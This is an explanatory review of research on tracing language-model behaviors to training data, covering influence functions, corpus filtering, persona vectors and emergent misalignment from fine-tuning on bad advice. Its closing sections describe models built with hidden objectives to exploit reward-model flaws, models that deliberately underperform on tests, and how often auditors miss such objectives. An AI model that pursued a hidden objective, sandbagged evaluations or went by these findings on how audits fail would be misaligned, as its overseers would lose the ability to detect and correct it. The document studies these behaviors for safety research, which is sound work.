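Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether these three methods find the sentences that taught a model something. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they studied, such as a grammatical pattern, they removed the sentences that had it and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests the first model had learned the answer from the removed sentences. Then they ranked the training sentences by influence and checked how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

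Each grammar item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. The researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the unacceptable version from its influence on the acceptable one, which cancels out whatever the two versions share. The table gives the share of top-ten sentences that had the property, using the highest result from the three methods.

| Property | Example pair | Share of the top ten |
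|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% |
| Limits on moving question words | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
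| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | As above | 26% |

The check by retraining worked well for some of the grammar. Without the relevant sentences, accuracy on words that need a negation fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The check worked less well for facts. The filtered Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but its accuracy on the 3,221 facts it could have learned fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts, so it must also have got about 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by interference. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can lead the model to correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But if removing data can produce so many gains by accident, it probably produced some of the 261 losses by accident too, and no attribution method could trace those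 to sentences about the fact.

BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found the reflexive sentences perfectly, probably because the test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". It did about as well as the best attribution method on question words, and worse on everything else.

### Are the unexpected sentences mistakes?

Many of the sentences that lacked a property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both link a boy to a masculine pronoun. For reflexives, the share of top-ten sentences with the full pattern was higher in models trained on less text, which may mean that models trained on more text drew on more indirect evidence.

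Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC to trace facts in the Wikipedia model to training sentences. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. This is surprising because only sentences with both names can state the fact.

These results could mean that K-FAC often picks the wrong sentences. Single names are far more common than pairs, so a poor method would return many of them. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think this happened because they scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives one mention of a name more weight in a very short sentence.

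But the results could also reflect how the model answers. Training on a sentence that mentions only Buenos Aires makes the model more likely to produce that name in general, which could help it give the right answer when asked for a capital. Other researchers have found that models can recall some facts even when no training sentence contains both names. The retraining check can't distinguish between the two explanations, because for names with fewer than 30,000 mentions it removed the sentences with one name as well as those with both. Only sentences with both names count as correct in the precision figures, so some apparent misses were among the sentences removed.

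Two other experiments show that both explanations can be right. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could not have met these facts before, so the researchers knew which documents had taught them, and any document a method missed was clearly a mistake. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero.

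Yu and colleagues traced the mistakes to the loss derivative. By the end of training, the model predicts the key word in a document almost perfectly, so the derivative for that word is close to zero. A document can therefore look unimportant in the finished model even though the model learned a fact from it. Averaging over all the document's words weakens the key word's contribution further. The researchers divided out the effect of the model's confidence and scored each document by its highest-scoring words only. For one simple method, the share of correct documents rose from 1% to 100%. Across methods and data sets, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

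Dai and colleagues found strong evidence that indirect examples can matter. They trained small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. For reflexives, one of these was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which lacks the relative clause found in the test sentences. They then removed all 60,000 sentences and retrained from the same starting weights.

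Removing the sentences the method selected lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns and all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test items also lowered accuracy less, so the method had found more than matching words. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the evidence removed had been chosen for another pattern.

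The largest drops, however, were mostly in patterns that the models had barely learned, where removing data may only have disturbed a fragile preference for certain test sentences. The hand-written filters may also have missed some direct examples. Even so, influential sentences without the pattern are not necessarily errors. A similar test for facts would be to remove only the high-scoring sentences with one name and then retrain. The 66% probably includes both real evidence and mistakes, but the proportions will remain unknown until someone runs that test.

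### The same bad advice in different models

If attribution can estimate how much each document counted, it can also show whether the same documents have different weights in two models. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning on bad examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. The questions ranged from household emergencies to what the model would do as ruler of the world.

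The researchers scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched the direction that would make the model's misaligned answers more likely and its aligned ones less likely. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned the original model again. They did this 12 times for each condition, varying the random seed and the order of the data. For comparison, they also removed examples according to WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

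| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Every example is bad career advice, and each appeared once, so a list of documents would give no reason to treat them differently. In terms of the 1990 definition, the examples have equal frequencies but different effects. Their effects differed across the whole ranking. Training on only the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than training on a random tenth, and training on only the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less.

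Models trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned, though. Models also seem to have learned less from these examples in general. Those trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for those trained on the full data. Part of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore come from how well models learned the narrow habit from each set.

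Paulo and colleagues then compared rankings across 11 models from the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families. For bad advice about cars, the correlation between two models' rankings was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Errors in the scores would make any two rankings differ, but rankings from different training seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so most of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the models.

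The disagreement also mattered in practice. When Paulo and colleagues used scores from Qwen or Llama to choose which examples to remove from Olmo's training data, Olmo's misalignment changed less than when they used Olmo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family didn't clearly agree more than scores from models in different families.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a composite for a particular learner. The documents and their frequencies were the same for every model, but the weights differed, as the kernel equation allows. However, the weights cover only 5,900 fine-tuning examples and one kind of behavior. The trillions of tokens of pretraining affect the weights only indirectly, by determining how each model responds to the advice.

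### When deleting influential examples does little

Other researchers got weaker results with the same kind of score. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often four open models decline questions that nobody can answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on this behavior, selected 2.5% of them from either end of the ranking, and deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were small and unstable, and some went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

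Next, Luo and colleagues kept the questions in the same examples and rewrote the answers. The models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when none of them were. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The kernel equation suggests a reason. If the model already predicts the original answer well, deleting the example removes only a small update. An unexpected new answer has a large loss derivative, and because the question is the same, its kernel with the query may still be large. A high score could then mean that giving an example a new answer would change a behavior, even if the original answer contributed little to it. Paulo and colleagues' deletions may have worked better because they removed eight times as large a share of the data, and because all of the deleted examples taught much the same habit.

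The choice of attribution method also affects which documents seem important. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some used gradients, and others used the models' internal states, text embeddings or shared words. The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. These predictions were often more than 75% accurate within a family of methods, but at most 65% accurate between gradient methods and any other family. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers didn't test which rankings were correct, but methods that disagree this much can't all estimate the same quantity well.

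### Scoring documents against a trait

Scores can also mislead when the query represents the behavior poorly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, but also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When this answer was the query, an influence function gave high ranks to training documents about legal terms and tax relief, because it scores documents by their effect on the whole answer and not just on its malice.

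Concept Influence replaces the answer with a direction inside the model. For any input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Earlier researchers had found directions in these lists that correspond to traits such as being evil or flattering the user. If $v$ is such a direction and $a(x)$ is the list of activations for a test input $x$, the score is

$$\nabla\big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

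The Hessian and the document's gradient are the same as before, but the query is now the strength of the trait in the activations instead of the loss on one answer.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on four data sets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to math problems. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and fine-tuned the model again. On all four data sets, choosing examples with Concept Influence had a larger effect on how evil the model's answers were than choosing them with ordinary influence functions. In some cases, training on just the top 10–20% of examples made the model more evil than training on all of them. The model's evil score was near 1 out of 100 after training on all of the insecure code, and roughly ten times that after training on only the selected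 examples.

The method isn't faster than an influence function, because it needs the same gradients. Kowal and colleagues get most of the speed they report from two simpler methods, which they derive from it by leaving out the Hessian and the gradients. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to estimate the Hessian.

| Method | What it compares with the query or direction | Seconds |
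|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient of the training example | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient of the training example | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activations for the training answer, minus those for the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector filter | Activations for the training answer | 57 |

At these speeds, scoring 332 million documents would take about 12 years with Concept Influence and seven months with the vector filter. The faster methods worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions. But for the faulty math solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

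The vector filter did better on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

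These methods work only if someone has already thought of the trait and found a direction for it. They can help explain a problem that developers suspect, but they would not have led anyone to check whether a student model likes owls.

### Following the training run

The methods so far use gradients from a single copy of the model. Trajectory-based methods use the training log to follow each example's effect through the rest of the run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyze a method that estimates what would happen if example $z$ had been missing from the batch at step $s$ and everything else had stayed the same. Leaving out the batch size, its formula is

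$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q; w_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z; w_s)$$

The formula uses the example's gradient from the step when the model trained on it, before the model had learned its content. The product in brackets accounts for how every later step changed that gradient's effect on the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, each later step keeps 99% of the effect in a direction with curvature 1, so about 37% remains after 100 steps. Domingos's sum includes each example's direct effect but not how later training changed it. This formula includes both, and it doesn't require training to reach a minimum.

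Calculating the score requires the order of the batches, the learning rates and the model's state at points during training, as well as the list of documents. Deng and colleagues note that replaying a recorded training log removes the errors from guessing the order or the learning rates. The largest remaining mismatch was that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW, a version of Adam, which scales the step for each weight.

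Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared its estimates with the results of retraining. For GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

The remaining error came mostly from treating each later step as linear, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. In the smaller experiments, estimates were almost perfect for examples near the end of training but much worse for early ones. A pretraining run can have tens of thousands of steps, so its earliest documents would probably be the hardest to score, even with a complete log.

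### Does attribution help people choose training data?

If scores reflect how much documents contribute, developers should be able to use them to choose better data. A fine-tuning test in *dattri-LLM* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. The software scored every example in a batch against a small set of target examples and skipped the lowest-scoring ones. The resulting models predicted summaries of conversations better than models trained on everything, which had overfitted to less relevant data.

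Deng and colleagues found that choosing training examples by their estimated effect over the next 2 to 10 steps usually worked as well as or better than scoring them over a whole run and then starting training again. Estimating effects over more steps includes more of an example's influence but also accumulates more error.

The case for using attribution in pretraining is weaker. Matlin and colleagues argue for it but report no new experiments. They also explain why the most influential documents in one run are not necessarily the ones to use more of in the next. A document that taught the model something may be useless once the model has learned it, and one that contributed nothing early on may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites.

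In 2025, Zachary Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small Pythia model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores for toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning the 2% of tokens that seemed most responsible, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

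That is a large improvement, but it came partly from changing the scores and partly from using them. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the result carries over to a new corpus, or that attribution beats a low-compute classifier once the compute needed for the scores is included. They propose comparing attribution with simpler ways of choosing data, using the same total compute, and accept that their position fails if attribution doesn't do better.

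### What a score belongs to

Even a perfectly accurate score measures the effect of a document, or at best of a word in it, without identifying which property had that effect. Suppose a training example tells someone to quit their job without notice. The advice is wrong, confident, brief and about work. The example's gradient combines all of these properties, and the score measures their total effect.

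To find out which properties of the bad advice mattered, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing examples by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The researchers could predict which examples would make the model worse, but did not convincingly explain why.

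Another experiment mixed good and bad advice in equal amounts. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC was clearly worse, yet removing data by EK-FAC's influence scores changed misalignment at least as much as removing it by WildGuard's ratings. How people would label the documents therefore does not fully explain how the documents affected misalignment.

Kowal and colleagues tried to identify influential properties of the training data, instead of individual documents, by grouping the training examples with features from another language model. Their method linked the evil trait to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. These groups are easier to understand than a list of documents, and removing them changed the trait more than removing the groups picked by ordinary influence functions. But documents about conspiracy theories also share a tone,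 a vocabulary and perhaps a source, and Matlin and colleagues warn that any of these could produce the same score.

The single-word scores that Yu and colleagues used have a similar limit, because the model's activations at each word already depend on the text before it. Researchers would need examples of advice that is confident but correct, or wrong but hesitant, to find out whether the bad advice affected the model because it was confident or because it was wrong.

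## Which tests identify the regularity itself?

Researchers can separate properties that usually occur together by changing the training data and training a new model, or by changing the inputs to a finished one. Biologists used the second method when they showed cardboard heads to gull chicks. Researchers can also look at how a model represents its training examples, or hide an objective in a model and see whether auditors find it.

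### Removing a construction from the training data

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with singular nouns. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked how language models learn this construction. They found it 2,448 times in their corpus of 100 million words, or in about one utterance in 4,700.

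The researchers tested models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated acceptable and that weren't in the corpus. To pass, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four faulty versions. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three left out the article, the adjective or the number. Random guessing would pass 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, and models trained without any of the 2,448 instances still passed 47%. Because the search for instances could have missed some, the researchers also planted 300 examples of a wrong word order to see how much a model could learn from that many, and the results barely changed.

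Other sentences must therefore have taught the models much of what they knew about the construction. To find out which, Misra and Mahowald removed several related patterns along with the construction. They replaced the removed text with more of the remaining corpus, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows how each removal changed the probability that models gave to correct phrases, after adjusting for how common the individual words were.

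| Also removed | Instances | Further drop |
|---|---|---|
| "The beautiful five days" and similar phrases | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few days", "a couple bottles" and similar phrases | 55,373 | Large |
| The same, plus sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go" | 62,744 | Large |
| Text that made adjectives more common than numbers after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | 571,874 | Small |

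Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although someone reading the corpus would probably have picked them as the main source because they differ from the construction by only one word. The models seem to have relied more on phrases that treat several things as a single amount.

They also relied on a simpler pattern, that adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers did. Evening this out had one of the largest effects. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether results like these reflect real generalization or only leftover word combinations. Word combinations clearly contributed, but they can't explain everything, because models that only counted sequences of up to four words scored 0% on the test. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on a corpus with the order "ninety whopping a pages" in place of the correct one. Those models scored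 37% on that order, less than the 47% that other models scored on the correct order without being trained on it.

Abhinav Patil and colleagues extended this approach to fifteen grammatical patterns in 2024. For each pattern, they removed the sentences containing it from a Wikipedia corpus, and the models' accuracy generally fell only modestly.

A filtered corpus can show that a model learned a pattern from other sentences, but researchers have to guess which ones. Misra and Mahowald describe forming such guesses as the hardest part of extending their method to other constructions. Dai and colleagues avoided guessing by using an influence function to choose the sentences before they retrained. For one pattern, agreement between words such as "this" and their nouns, the chosen sentences included "It is not positioned to compete with those products." This sentence has the same agreement, but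 its noun wasn't on the filter's word list.

Across 11 patterns, the chosen sentences typically met the structural conditions in the filters 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. This suggests that the models were learning from shared structure. But people wrote those conditions by hand, so the comparison would miss any structure they didn't include. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't identify which structures matter for a given pattern. They would need a hypothesis to do that, although they found the documents without one.

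### Adding words that no one has used before

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences to a corpus instead of removing them. The added sentences contained invented words, so the researchers knew exactly how often each word appeared in the training data. They studied seven grammatical patterns, adding up to 100 sentences per test item to 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia.

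One pattern was that some verbs need an object. If "wug" stands for an invented verb of this kind, a model should score "some trees wugged the car" higher than "some trees wugged". Some models were trained on the correct test sentence itself. Others were trained on a sentence with the same structure but different words, such as "no street can wug the city". A third group was trained on a sentence with a different structure as well, such as "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", where the object of "wug" is "what".

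Models learned when they were trained on the test sentences themselves. When the training sentences differed from the test sentences only in the words around the new one, the models learned four of the seven patterns. They rarely learned anything useful from sentences with a different structure, and for verbs that need an object, more of these sentences made them much worse. The new verb came last in those sentences, and the models seem to have learned that nothing should follow it. The researchers had included the sentences as evidence for one regularity, but the models used a simpler one that also fit them.

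The filtered-corpus studies used different tasks, which may explain why these results seem to contradict theirs. Misra and Mahowald tested a new arrangement of familiar words, using a corpus that was about six times as large and contained tens of thousands of related phrases. Oba and colleagues tested what models could learn about an unfamiliar word from at most 100 sentences.

Their invented words were also unusually uninformative, because each was an arbitrary tag with no recognizable parts and no plural ending. When the researchers repeated three of the tests with made-up words that resembled English and had ordinary plural endings, models chose correctly 81–91% of the time before training on any added sentences, compared with 47–62% for the tags. Part of the failure therefore came from removing cues that real text usually provides. Those cues also make filtered-corpus results harder to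 interpret, since a model that seems to have learned something more abstract could be using a plural "s".

### Tracing a component of the model to its data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) started from a part of the model instead of a pattern in the text. Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text. Some of these, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If "Marie" was followed by "Curie" earlier in a document, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie".

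Chen and colleagues used an influence function, restricted to one head's weights, to estimate how each training example affects that head's ability to continue repetitions. They then retrained four small Pythia models through the part of training in which induction heads form. When they ignored the updates from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random examples had no such effect.

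Many of the top examples were computer code or markup, and some were nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczgAczg", which a developer cleaning the corpus would probably have removed.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns in these examples and write programs that produced new text with the same patterns. Adding this text strengthened the induction heads by about 10–16% in the four models. This is better evidence about the regularity than deleting documents provides, because the new text kept the repetitive structure but replaced the original content.

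The most influential documents affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. Models trained with and without the extra copies eventually reached similar levels. The heads also kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during the period they studied. Repetition is so common in text that the heads didn't depend on any small set of documents. A researcher who deleted a few of the influential documents and looked only at the finished model could wrongly conclude that repetition didn't matter.

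The method also depends on knowing what a component does before looking for its origins, and induction heads are among the best understood parts of language models. Chen and colleagues applied the method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters as well, but didn't retrain them to check the results.

### Editing the inputs to a finished model

Changing the input requires much less computation than retraining and tests the model people want to understand, but it still requires an idea of what to change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated that step for models that judge whether a hypothesis is true, false or uncertain given a premise.

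A language model read unlabeled training examples in small batches and proposed superficial patterns that might predict the label. It had to write each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any example, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains "never". The researchers merged duplicates and discarded faulty programs, which reduced the 625 candidates to 172. They tested whether each pattern was associated with a label in one part of the data, repeated the test in another part, and kept the ten that scored highest. They had set the limit of ten, so other patterns may also have passed.

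The next step was to find out whether trained models used the ten patterns. A language model made small edits to remove a pattern from an example without changing the correct answer, and a second model checked the edits. In a human audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct answer. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the trained model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. The table shows some of the ten patterns. An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present.

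| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | True | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Uncertain | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | False | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | False | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT |
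| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | False | 3.4 | −6.7 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | False | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The odds ratios come from the data alone, so they were the same for both models, and you could not have learned from them that BERT used three patterns that RoBERTa didn't. The estimated effects of those three patterns on RoBERTa were below 3 points and could easily have been zero.

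Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in its data. That is true in general, but this example is weak support. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed for BERT. The pattern must therefore have failed the test of statistical significance, possibly because it occurs in only 1% of the examples labeled false, which left too few to test.

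They also tested models that classify reviews as positive or negative. None of the 13 patterns they could test passed, though all were lists of words such as "stupid" or "superb" that predict the label well. They explain that such words are what the task measures, so a model that used them wouldn't be taking a shortcut. But the test measures use, whether or not the use is legitimate. In toxic comment detection, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect of any pattern, at about 67 points, even though insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. A better explanation for the reviews may be that an edited review still contains other signs of the same opinion. The result would then show that the models didn't need those particular words, but not that they made no use of words of that kind.

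Edits can also change more than researchers intend. Removing a negation may make a sentence longer or less natural, and when several patterns occurred together, the edits usually removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. When they removed the patterns in toxic comments one at a time, one of the ten no longer passed the test for BERT.

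### What a log can add to a test of the model

Once researchers know that a model uses a shortcut, they may want to know what it would have answered without the shortcut. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that this answer can depend on the training data.

Suppose a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies and uses gender as a shortcut. For each biography, an editor produces one version for each gender and changes nothing else. The model judges every version, and a weighted average of its answers becomes the new prediction:

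$$f^*(x) = \sum_s P_{\text{train}}(s \mid \text{content of } x)\; M(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the biography with the gender set to $s$, and $M(x_s)$ is the model's probability that the person has a given occupation. The weight is the share of people with gender $s$ among training biographies with the same job-related content. Matton and colleagues prove that using these weights gives a predictor with the lowest error among all predictors whose error doesn't depend on how gender and occupation are associated. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities correctly and that, within each occupation, gender is unrelated to the rest of the biography.

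Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that someone is a surgeon if the biography says "he" and a 50% chance if it says "she". If 80% of the training biographies with this content were about men, the best answer without the pronoun is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If only 20% were about men, it is 58%. The model could give the same two answers in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which average is right. The proportion of men generally can't be determined from the model and unlabeled test data, but someone with the training data could estimate it by counting.

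The weights can sometimes be recovered from the language model's own probabilities for each version of the text. This works if those probabilities match the training data and the versions differ in probability only because of gender. Matton and colleagues provide checks for violations of these assumptions and recommend equal weights when the checks fail. In the example, equal weights would give 70%, but they would still rank all the biographies in the same order as the best predictor. The log therefore makes the probabilities accurate here but doesn't improve the ranking.

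The difference between 90% and 50% already shows how much the model relies on gender, so the log isn't needed to measure that. This method also doesn't discover the shortcut, because someone has to know that gender is the problem before making the edits.

### Reading the training data through the model

Some traits are too broad to remove by editing a word. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as being evil, flattering users and making up facts. To find a trait's direction, they instructed a model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Concept Influence later used the same kind of direction.

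Runjin Chen and colleagues used the vectors to forecast the effects of fine-tuning before it began. For each training question $x_i$, they compared the training answer $y_i$ with the answer $y'_i$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$\text{projection difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the model's average activation over an answer and $v$ is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the training answers average 3 along the evil direction and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 2. Like the loss derivative, the subtraction gives little weight to answers the model would have given anyway.

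They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data sets that included harmful advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to math problems. Data sets with larger projection differences generally produced more of the trait. The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model along a persona vector, and this shift correlated with the strength of the trait at 0.76 to 0.97. This measurement requires the finished model, so it can explain a change in character but can't predict it.

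Vectors for the wrong traits also correlated with the outcomes, at 0.34 to 0.86. The upper end is high enough that a large shift along the evil direction could partly reflect a general decline in the model's behavior. The vectors carry information about particular traits but don't separate them completely.

The method also found examples that text-based filters had missed. The researchers took collections of real conversations and removed the examples that a language model flagged as visibly showing the trait. Training on the remaining examples with the highest projection differences still strengthened the trait. For example, some requests for romantic role-play scored high for flattery, and some answers to vague questions scored high for making up facts. Many of these examples had nothing obviously wrong with them, because their effect depended on how they differed from the model's usual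 answers.

Like an influence score, a high projection difference doesn't identify which property of an example changes the model. Researchers could change one property of an answer at a time, such as how certain it sounds, and measure the projection again, which would be much faster than retraining. They would still need to retrain at least once to confirm that the change in projection predicts a change in the model.

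### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the tests so far, researchers knew which behavior or trait they were studying, but in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organized a blind audit in which the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. Marks's team built a model whose hidden objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models are the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and they sometimes have flaws that the model being trained can exploit.

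The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, though it had never been rewarded for doing so. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. Holding out those five flaws served the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun, but only the people who designed the objective could have known to hold them out.

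Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, using prompts designed to reveal the model's behavior, and examining its activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed to find the objective.

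One failure is little evidence about how much access matters. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which they needed. The data also made this objective easier to find than many others would be, because they included documents that plainly described the reward models' flaws, and a team that suspected something of the kind could search for those documents. By contrast, the log of an agent that learns to run right because the coin is always there contains no document describing that behavior.

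Later audits had mixed results. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining findings from many attempts raised this to 42%. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a game in which one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately performed badly on tests. A second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with planted behaviors, supports the concern about revealing documents. Auditing agents did better on models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it than on models that had learned it from examples.

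### Can anyone test for a regularity they have not thought of?

Each of these tests leaves some of the search to a person and some to a program or an auditor.

| Test | What it needs | What someone must specify first |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a corpus | Data and retraining | The pattern to test and the sentences that might teach it |
| Influence ranking with retraining | Data, weights and retraining | Test questions for the behavior |
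| Tracing a component | Data, checkpoints and retraining | A component whose function is known |
| Editing inputs | The model, plus data if a program proposes the edits | The kinds of pattern to consider |
| Persona vectors | Data and weights | A trait |
| Blind audit | The model, and preferably its data | Nothing, though scoring the audit requires a known answer |

Ravuru and Srivastava did not tell their system to look for identity groups in the toxic comments. It still found words for six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, because comments that mentioned those groups were more often labeled toxic. It missed the other two, male and female.

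Its search was also limited to patterns that a short program can detect, so it would usually miss a writer's style or a topic that runs through a whole document. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to a set of human preferences about how precisely answers follow instructions, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the search whether those data contain no superficial cues or only cues that such programs can't express.

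A test can also reveal a problem before anyone has a hypothesis about its cause. The models that Dai and colleagues trained got 82% of the test items about the word "only" right, which suggests that they had learned the pattern fairly well, but they had apparently relied on something narrow that this score didn't reveal. Removing the 2.5% of sentences selected using the influence function lowered their accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

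Researchers can plant hidden objectives in models to estimate how often audits would miss one. If auditors find 42% of the planted objectives, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. The estimate applies only to objectives like the planted ones, and people can plant only objectives they have already thought of.
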